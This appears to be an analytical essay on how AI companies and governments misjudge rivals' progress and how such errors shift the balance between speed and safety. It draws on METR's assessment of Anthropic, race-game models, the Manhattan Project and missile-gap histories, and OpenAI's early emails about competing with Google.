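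METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A competitor with the full version might not have learned as much as Anthropic feared, since METR thought much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers weren't sure how to interpret it either.

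The published numbers leave a lot of room for error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate of Anthropic's rate of improvement, based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but only 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. After six months, a competitor that assumed Anthropic was still improving at the old rate would have missed about two months' worth of progress at that rate if the true figure was 1.3, six months' worth if it was 2, and a year's worth if it was 3.

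Companies also leave information out of the public versions of their documents. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. Anthropic had also held back material from a report in February. Reviewers for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had access to five passages missing from the public version of that report, as well as some results of internal monitoring.

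News reports can then omit further qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarizes METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but leaves out that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks. An executive who read only that summary might expect equally fast progress on messier work, for which METR had much less evidence.

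No one, including the company that makes a product, can know in advance how the public will respond to it. For months before ChatGPT came out, developers could pay OpenAI to use closely related models. Google could have tested those models, but the tests wouldn't have shown how many people wanted to chat with one.

### Research on how managers judge competitors

People can misjudge competitors even when the information is available. Clark and Montgomery (1996), in *Perceiving Competitive Reactions*, had 61 business students and 100 executives play a simulation in which teams ran competing companies. In each round, the teams wrote down whether they were reacting to a competitor and whether they thought a competitor had reacted to them. Of 123 reactions, the targets noticed 26, or 21%. Teams also reported 49 reactions that hadn't happened, so only about a third of the reactions they perceived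 were real.

Overall, the teams were right 71% of the time, less than the 76% a team could have scored by always answering that nobody had reacted. Missing a reaction also hurt a team's results.

*Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis* (Zajac and Bazerman, 1991) attributes this sort of failure to managers not thinking enough about what their competitors will decide, especially when those decisions depend on what others do. If several companies see the same rise in demand and each builds a factory to meet it, the industry ends up with too many factories. The article uses this idea to explain overcapacity, failed new businesses and companies that pay too much for acquisitions, but it offers a framework rather than experimental evidence.

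In a 1999 experiment on market entry, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had groups of 12 to 16 people decide, without consulting each other, whether to enter a market that had room for a fixed number of winners. The winners shared $50, with more for those who ranked higher, and every other entrant lost $10. If there was room for four winners and nine people entered, the group's total profit would be zero, because five of them would lose $10 each. In some rounds chance decided the ranking, and in others it depended on how well people did at puzzles or trivia.

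More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. The effect was strongest among volunteers who knew when they signed up that skill would matter, and as a group those entrants usually lost money. They seemed to forget that the other volunteers also considered themselves good at trivia, an error Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect.

The players also had to forecast how many people would enter, and many entered even when they expected the average entrant to lose. They had noticed the competition but thought they were better, which differs slightly from the blind spot that Zajac and Bazerman described. Overconfidence may not be the only cause, because people also seem to like uncertain bets in fields where they feel competent.

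*What Competition?* (Moore, Oesch and Zietsma, 2007) found similar self-absorption outside the laboratory. Company founders and people who had decided against starting a company had both thought mainly about their own abilities and much less about the strength of the competition. The researchers' experiment also showed that this focus on themselves can make people too timid. Too many people entered markets that looked easy, but too few entered ones that looked hard, as the textbook chapter *Overconfidence* explains.

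AI leaders don't seem to ignore their competitors, since Musk and his colleagues wrote about Google constantly. They also have more at stake than someone playing for $50, and every new release gives them a chance to correct their opinions. Some narrower findings do seem to apply to them. When Musk wrote in February 2018 that there was "little chance of OpenAI being a serious force if I focus on Tesla AI", he made OpenAI's prospects depend on his own actions. His forecasts that year also left out a decision by another company, Microsoft, which is the type of mistake that Zajac and Bazerman describe. The result about hard markets might help explain his pessimism, because competing with Google looked extremely hard.

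The theory of blind spots also suggests that AI companies could build too many data centres, because each plans to serve many of the same customers. But overcapacity wouldn't prove that they had misjudged each other, because they could all have overestimated demand.

Musk had a rule for avoiding such mistakes. "In general, always overestimate competitors," he told Altman in December 2018. Clark and Montgomery's simulation offers some support for this. Late in the game, teams that perceived more reactions from competitors did better, whether or not the reactions were real. Worry may have kept those teams alert, or better teams may simply have paid more attention to competitors. But the teams were selling fictional consumer goods, so one that rushed because of an imagined threat could waste money but couldn't release something dangerous.

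### Who gains from a wrong estimate

The errors described so far are honest mistakes, but many people who talk about a rival's progress also stand to gain from making it look better or worse than it is.

| Speaker | Useful misstatement | What the speaker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers | Overestimate of their customers' rivals, including foreign ones | Customers buy more, and export controls look pointless |
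| Companies raising money | Underestimate of rivals' models, or overestimate of their resources | Investors back a likely winner, or accept that the company needs more money |
| Companies seeking regulation | Overestimate of how fast other developers are advancing | Rules for the whole industry seem urgent |
| Companies resisting regulation | Overestimate of foreign rivals | Rules look like a gift to another country |
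| Officials seeking budgets | Overestimate of foreign rivals | Legislators pay for a response |
| Officials defending export controls | Underestimate of foreign rivals | The controls seem to be working |

Companies that need money have reasons to exaggerate both their weaknesses and their strengths, sometimes in the same message. In October 2020 Altman texted Musk, who had publicly complained about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". Later in the message, he called OpenAI's GPT-3 "the most powerful language model in existence". Both statements could be true, since a lab can have the best language model and still be much poorer than its rival. But both also helped Altman, because the first justified taking Microsoft's money and the second suggested that OpenAI was using it well.

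People with something to gain from an estimate can still be right, and they are often the best informed, so ignoring them all would leave mostly people who know very little. When Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that investors were keen, he wanted OpenAI to raise money from them, but he was right. Huang would like to sell more chips to China, which is a good reason to check his statements about Chinese AI, but he also knows more than most of his critics about who is buying chips.

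Estimates are easier to trust when people who want different things agree on them. In early 2018 Musk wanted OpenAI to become part of Tesla, and in 2020 Altman was defending its partnership with Microsoft, yet both said OpenAI needed billions of dollars to compete with Google.

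## How a wrong belief about a rival changes the choice between speed and safety

Overestimating a rival can make a company cut its safety work or protect it, depending on whether the company is ahead or behind. The following example is invented, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Two developers are racing to finish a powerful AI system, and each can go faster by giving up some of its safety effort, such as testing:

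performance = starting capability + 4 × share of safety effort given up

Suppose a leader at 10 faces a rival at 7, and either could gain 4 points by dropping safety entirely. The rival could then reach at most 11, which the leader can match while keeping 75% of its safety effort. If the leader wrongly believes that the rival is at 9, it prepares for the rival to reach 13 and keeps only 25%.

Suppose a laggard at 7 faces a leader at 12. The laggard can't get past 11, so it can't win and gains nothing by cutting safety. But if it believes that the leader is at 10 and won't cut its own safety effort, it will think it can catch up by reducing its safety effort to 25%.

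| Who is mistaken | Rival's true capability | What it believes | Safety effort with a correct belief | Safety effort with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader at 10 | 7 | 9 (overestimate) | 75% | 25% |
| Leader at 10 | 9 | 7 (underestimate) | 25% | 75% |
| Laggard at 7 | 12 | 10 (underestimate) | 100% | 25% |
| Laggard at 7 | 10 | 12 (overestimate) | 25% | 100% |

A leader that overestimates its rival becomes more reckless, while a laggard that does so becomes more careful. Underestimating a rival has the opposite effects. Musk's rule of always overestimating competitors would therefore be risky advice for a company in front.

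The mistakes also affect who wins. A leader that thinks its rival is at 7 when the rival is at 9 stops at a performance of 11, which the rival can match while keeping half its safety effort. The leader might lose, but the winner would still have been more careful than the leader would have been with accurate information. The laggard that cuts its safety effort to 25% against a leader at 12 loses anyway, so the cut is dangerous only if the laggard deploys its system.

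The example assumes that both developers will do whatever it takes to win. Real developers would also worry about causing a disaster, and several researchers have built models that include this concern.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum (the "spread" in the formulas below), with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

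A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team's payoff is 1 minus the teams' enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where no team cares who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

For each of three levels of knowledge, Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

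If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, all of them choose the same safety level. A team that lowered its level slightly would win a little more often, but it would also make its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

safety = spread / (number of teams × enmity)

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks:

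safety = own capability / (enmity × (number of teams − 1) + 1)

If everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second team:

safety = lead / enmity

This formula comes from the second team's decision about whether to try to overtake the leader. To overtake, its safety level would have to be lower than the leader's by more than the lead, so its expected payoff from winning is at most the leader's safety level minus the lead. If it gives up, its expected payoff is (1 − enmity) × the leader's safety level. The leader can set its safety level so that these two payoffs are equal. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. In all three cases, safety can't rise above 1.

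The risks below follow from the formulas when enmity is 1 and the spread is 2. A spread of 2 means that the strongest possible team's advantage over the weakest is worth twice as much as dropping all safety precautions.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

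The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them. When teams know only their own capability, a team that cuts corners wins only if all the others are weak too. When they know everything, even a very capable leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind. As the spread in capability grows, both situations become rarer, but the chance that every team is weak falls faster than the chance of a close second.

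The pattern has exceptions. Full information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and the spread is small. Adding teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and the spread is large, because the winner is then less likely to have low capability.

Even when these teams don't know a capability, they know the odds exactly, so none of them believes anything false. The finding that information can raise risk therefore doesn't imply that mistakes lower it. With an enmity of 1, if a leader was ahead by 0.6 but thought it was ahead by only 0.2, following the formula would raise the risk of disaster from 40% to 80%.

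### How much a small lead is worth

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the slightest advantage wins the race for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two countries race to develop a dangerous military technology, and each has a performance equal to its capability minus its safety level. The chance of winning is:

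chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × (A's performance − B's performance)))

The number m measures the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10, and 99% when m is 50.

Races are usually more dangerous when giving up a little safety greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate this with the early history of nuclear weapons. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew what extra effort would achieve, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the US to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and its spending rose sharply.

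This model has the same three levels of knowledge: unknown capabilities, private capabilities (each country knows only its own) and public capabilities. When capabilities are revealed, countries that find they are far apart compete less, but countries that find they are nearly level drop most of their safety precautions to get ahead. In the plotted example, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. Unknown capabilities are never more dangerous than private ones.

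In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that revealing capabilities is better than keeping them private unless the race is highly decisive. They also say that public knowledge stops countries from "mistakenly believing they are behind". But their mathematics doesn't quite cover such mistakes. Each country knows both capabilities in the public case, only its own in the private case, and neither in the unknown case, but it always knows the correct odds for whatever it is uncertain about. It may happen to face an unusually strong rival, but it never confidently believes something false, such as that the rival already has hundreds of missiles.

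Emery-Xu and his co-authors also considered races in which the loser's safety affects the risk, as it would if both countries tested their technology. Both countries then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. The hypothetical laggard's pointless cut to 25% is more worrying in such a race.

People can also be wrong about how decisive a lead would be. An executive who knows exactly how good a rival's model is may still cut too much safety work because they think a two-month lead will decide the race.

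### Beliefs about what a rival will do

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop, after which they cannot restart. Progress by the firm in front raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

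In one version, each firm would like to stop if the other did, but suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster, which is certain. With moderate trust, they might both stop at once or both race to disaster. With high trust, a race to disaster becomes very unlikely.

In this model, unlike the older ones, a false belief could be fatal. Two firms that are equally good at building AI and willing to stop could still race because each misjudges the other. Better monitoring doesn't always help. If each firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, both may wait for the other to stop first.

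*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart. It finds that firms have more trouble holding each other to a safe pace when their newest capabilities stay hidden for a time, because a firm that breaks the pact can build a larger lead before the other responds. This is another reason unreleased models make it harder for rivals to trust each other.

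A firm's fear that its rival will release early can also be self-fulfilling. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can release a possibly unsafe AI product now or test it first. In some circumstances, each firm would do whatever it expected the other to do. If both expect an early release, both release early, so neither has misjudged the other. The researchers also found that firms can wait too long because each hopes to learn from the other's release.

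A company may also doubt a rival's sincerity. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two labs that each have a private system for detecting serious dangers. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because a warning might persuade the rival to slow down, the rival may suspect the lab of exaggerating the danger. A lab that shows only its most alarming evidence can make this suspicion worse.

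The labs can also get stuck with thresholds for action that are too high, because each fears losing its place in the race, and then even a compelling warning may have no effect. A lab's warnings are most credible when its rival is close to being able to check the evidence for itself, so a lab that underestimates its rival could withhold a warning the rival would have believed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the winner takes nearly everything, a limited accident won't do much to persuade competitors to slow down unless it leads to new rules or liabilities that change what the winner gets.

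The number of competitors matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms put more into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a University of Chicago article, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a firm that stays out would suffer in a catastrophe anyway, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

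Evidence that its rivals are slowing down could change such a firm's mind. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if a firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about what one company can do alone. In his illustrative calculation, three racing labs get through the period of fastest progress in 18 months. A common rule limiting research would stretch that to 69 months, but one lab holding back alone would lengthen it much less. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, since no lab could get ahead. This is compatible with *Racing to the Precipice* because the two models concern different kinds of openness. In that paper, teams hurry because they learn that a rival is close, whereas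 in Gan's model they receive their rivals' discoveries and so have less to gain by hurrying.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two countries that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the countries think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. Otherwise, they are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and when the gap is wider, the leader may pause while the laggard races. A leader that mistook a distant rival for a close one could therefore race when a pause would serve it better.

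It is less clear whether people behave like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing an AI race in pairs. In each round, players chose either a safe move, which took them forward one step, or an unsafe one, which took them forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. Unsafe moves also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or drawing, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round.

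The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People took no fewer risks with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. In further analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Being ahead made players more cautious if both had just played safe, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, this effect seems to have disappeared or even reversed.

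The experiment offers good evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness, but weaker evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Players also knew their true position in the race, so the experiment didn't directly test the effect of false beliefs.

### The German atomic bomb

Two twentieth-century races provide better evidence, because historians now know what the other side was doing. Haydn Belfield describes both in his 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?*, relying mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner.

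The physicist Leo Szilárd had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years because he feared what it could lead to. But German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilárd came to believe that Hitler might get the bomb first. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American atomic programme. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941, and in its peak year the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP.

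There was no serious German programme to race against. In June 1942 Hitler decided not to attempt an atomic bomb. His advisers thought it would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, also couldn't rule out that a nuclear reaction would set fire to the atmosphere.

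The American physicist Edward Teller had a similar fear and privately urged the US government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. The scientists found that such a disaster was very unlikely, but some remained worried until after the first test.

Szilárd and Einstein gave their fear of Germany as their reason for acting, and records of that fear predate Roosevelt's decision to approve the bomb programme. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. But nobody could have known that in 1939. Hitler did not make his own decision about a bomb until eight months after Roosevelt approved the programme. The physicists were right that Germany might try to build a bomb, but they later kept assuming, wrongly, that it was trying.

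Correcting the mistake also made little difference. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb programme and left the Manhattan Project. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason, although others had much the same information. Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite the first nuclear test as a case where the US put speed ahead of safety, partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. But Germany had surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test, and was no longer a rival.

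An overestimate of Germany's progress therefore helped to start the project but can't explain why it continued to the end. In 1945 the US was still at war with Japan, and thousands of people had spent years building the bomb.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". A month after Sputnik, the secret Gaither Report warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, a danger that became known as the missile gap.

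According to Ellsberg, the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency thought in 1958 that the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs, possibly by 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961. The Army and Navy disagreed, but their objections had little influence. The Air Force stood to gain from a large missile programme, so its estimate needed more scrutiny than it got.

In 1961 new intelligence showed that Khrushchev had been bluffing. Ellsberg says the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, while the US had about 40. Even if he was off by a factor of ten, the earlier estimate was far too high. That estimate had also misled American planners about what the Soviet Union wanted. Ellsberg realized that if Khrushchev had planned a surprise attack, he would have built many more missiles while he had the chance.

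The US was ahead in missiles but believed it was behind. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that Khrushchev hoped his boasts would persuade the Americans to give up, as the laggard in the invented example does when it thinks the leader is out of reach. Instead, the Americans thought they could catch up and built missiles as fast as possible.

Belfield thinks the mistake may have brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by around five years. That seems too long for development, since the US attempted a test flight in June 1957, before the first successful Soviet test, and succeeded in November 1958. Five years is more plausible for stockpiling, but the US had only about 40 missiles when it discovered the error and more than 1,000 by 1965. Although some of those must already have been on order, the programme kept growing long after the original reason for the rush had gone.

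John F. Kennedy used the missile gap to attack his opponents before he became president, and Belfield says it is still unclear how far Kennedy believed in it. If he didn't, a more accurate estimate wouldn't have changed his mind.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Belfield worries that people who care about AI safety could one day support a crash programme to build AGI because they wrongly think a hostile country is about to build it first. His main example is an American project motivated by fear of China. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, similarly argue that the competition with China isn't really a race and isn't worth pursuing.

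But two cases can't establish how common such mistakes are, and Belfield picked two where the rival was weaker than people feared. When a reader raised this problem, he replied that he had meant to tell a cautionary tale and hadn't tried to find the overall pattern. He briefly mentions other cases. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, but the Soviet Union built only 93 of the model in question, and those couldn't reach the mainland United States. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. The US expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

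Another reader thought Belfield was judging the Manhattan Project with hindsight. The reader argued that a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it could justify a large programme. Belfield agreed that the scientists' original decision was defensible, but thought better information in 1942 would still have been valuable. He also found it striking that people kept working on the project once they had that information.

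The comparison with AI companies has further weaknesses. American scientists were wrong about whether Germany was trying to build a bomb at all. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are competing, and anyone can test the models they release, so their leaders are more likely to misjudge a rival's progress by a few months than to race against a rival that doesn't exist. A government project closed to outsiders, or a company that kept all its best models for internal use, would be closer to the German case.

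The missile gap also isn't a good test of the choice between speed and safety, because the danger came mainly from the number of missiles and what frightened leaders might do with them, while the danger in the race models comes from building something too carelessly. The atomic bomb fits those models better because physicists feared that a detonation might ignite the atmosphere, but they took the time to calculate whether it would.

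Unlike the Manhattan Project, AI companies also have customers. If the US had known in 1942 that Germany had given up on building a bomb, it would have lost its main reason to hurry. But an AI company that learned its nearest rival was a year behind could still make money by releasing its next model early.

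## Fear of Google at OpenAI, 2015 to 2020

OpenAI had nothing to sell in its first years, so its leaders' opinion of Google influenced their decisions more than it would once they had customers. That opinion was also a large part of why OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought almost definitely nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", run through some sort of nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Fortune (2025) also describes stopping Google's DeepMind from developing AI first as a big motivation at the time.

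Altman assumed that Google would probably build AGI first if nobody else tried, and that this would be bad, but he didn't estimate how far ahead Google was. The first assumption was reasonable in 2015, since Google owned both DeepMind and Google Brain and could outspend almost anyone. The second was about who should control AI, which benchmarks can't test. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, felt strongly about who should have that control. According to Field, he wanted to call the new lab Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

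### Hiring against DeepMind

On 11 December 2015, two hours before OpenAI's public launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team the next day. He wanted to raise everyone's pay before the offers arrived. The day after the launch, OpenAI increased the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* doesn't show whether DeepMind ever made those offers. Two months later Brockman listed what competitors were paying. The only DeepMind offer on his list was $250,000 a year, less than OpenAI's founders were earning by then. The figures for Facebook and Google Brain ran from $765,000 to $1.25 million, so those two were probably the more dangerous bidders.

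Musk still worried most about DeepMind. In February 2016, three weeks after DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, he wrote that its chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, but might not pass 50%. He based this estimate on DeepMind's resources and added an early version of his rule about overestimating competitors. A few days later he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

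On 25 February, according to The Tech Emails Files, an index of documents from the case, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, citing salaries in the field and how fast Musk wanted to grow. Musk agreed. DeepMind was making real progress, and its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players the next month. DeepMind hadn't built anything like a general AI by early 2019, but that doesn't refute Musk's odds, which had allowed for that outcome.

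OpenAI had already inflated its public promises for fear of looking small. When Brockman and Altman planned to raise $100 million, Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. OpenAI wrote in March 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Robertson (2026) reports that Musk, under questioning at the trial, put his total at $38 million but said he had also contributed his reputation.

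### From talent to computing power

By December 2016 Musk thought OpenAI was losing. "Deepmind is moving very fast," he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, and OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up". He wondered whether setting it up as a nonprofit had been a mistake, because people there felt less urgency, but he didn't mention a shortage of money. The email, Exhibit 559 at the trial, is good evidence of what he believed, since he wasn't trying to get anything from OpenAI by writing it.

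OpenAI's researchers came to the same doubt about the nonprofit for a different reason. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI mainly needed ideas from top people, and that large clusters of computers mattered less. But in June 2017 he wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He explained that a lab with more machines used to be able to run more experiments at once but couldn't speed up a single large one, so universities could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to use hundreds of graphics chips (GPUs) for one experiment. He thought a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive.

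This made Google's resource lead much more alarming. In July Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's lab 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He had worked at Google until 2015, but some of his information was clearly second-hand, including a story that Brain's experiments used up DeepMind's computing quota. He wrote that Brain had "an order of magnitude or two more GPUs than anyone", although by his own figures it had only five to seven times as many as Facebook. Even if he overestimated Brain's GPUs by a factor of ten, OpenAI was far behind.

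As a first remedy, Sutskever wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, reaching a total of perhaps $10 billion for AGI.

He also thought AGI could be close. He predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AIs would consistently win programming competitions. Neither had happened by 2020. He thought that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use enough computing to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. These forecasts help explain why the founders found Google's hardware so frightening, since a lab has little time to make up a shortage of computers if AGI is a few years away.

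### The fight over control

On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's software beat top professionals at the one-on-one version of Dota 2. That night Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event". He and the other founders then spent about six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

Musk and Brockman agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. According to notes of a September call, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said they had to work out how to turn the nonprofit into a "philanthropic endeavor" that was also some kind of corporation. He wanted the nonprofit to survive in some form. They disagreed about who would be in charge. Brockman understood that Musk wouldn't accept less than 50 to 60% of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly and he expected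 to end up with about a quarter of the votes on a board of 16.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they were afraid he would never give up that control. They shared his worry that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", and argued that it therefore made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator instead. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

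Musk had already stopped most of his funding. His last quarterly gift of $5 million was in May 2017. In August his money manager, Jared Birchall, told him he had held back the next gift and asked whether to keep doing so, and Musk said yes. Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations during the gap, according to OpenAI's March 2024 account.

Musk, by contrast, testified that the others assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that he believed them and then donated over $10 million more, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. If he meant the assurances of September 2017, most of that money must have been rent, because he had stopped the quarterly gifts but kept paying about $3 million a year for OpenAI's building, possibly through 2020. He also said he lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment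 to OpenAI* reports.

Both accounts have some support. Altman and his colleagues told Musk in September that they were happy to continue as a nonprofit. But Brockman wrote in his private notes on 6 November that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" (a company with a legal commitment to a public purpose). He also wrote that they couldn't honestly say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI says they never accepted Musk's terms and so never lied to him. Musk demanded control in his own emails, but OpenAI's more colourful claims, such as that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and talked about his children controlling AGI, rest mainly on its founders' recollections.

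At the trial Altman also objected to the proposed division of shares, which he thought undervalued Brockman and Sutskever's work, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. None of these disagreements was about how strong Google was.

### "Certain failure"

In November 2017 Brockman and Musk discussed how much money OpenAI needed. Brockman noted an upper limit of $150 million for 2018 and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI's longer-term goal was $10 billion. Musk warned him that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard that number. Musk had given about 70% of the cash so far, and said that others named on OpenAI's website had contributed nothing.

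According to OpenAI, Musk had changed his mind by mid-January 2018. He congratulated the team on a successful round of fundraising, agreed that they should try to raise $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency, and said they had solved the long-term funding problem. At the end of the month, he told them they were on a path to certain failure.

Very little about Google had changed in those two weeks. On 31 January Karpathy sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Google had 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called it an imperfect measure because not every company cared about publishing papers. Forty-two minutes later Musk forwarded it to OpenAI's leaders with his warning that everyone except Google would become irrelevant without "immediate and dramatic action".

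The plan for funding OpenAI had changed. Some of its safety staff had objected to the cryptocurrency sale, and in the same email Musk rejected it as a threat to OpenAI's credibility. His two opinions that month are consistent if he thought OpenAI could compete if it had $10 billion and was doomed otherwise. He may also have wanted to strengthen the case for merging OpenAI into Tesla, since by then he had spent several weeks trying to persuade the others to do so.

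Brockman replied that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers. He preferred to count working systems, and named two major demonstrations in five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota player. The comparison flattered OpenAI, because AlphaZero had taught itself to beat the best existing programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, while OpenAI's software played a limited version of one video game.

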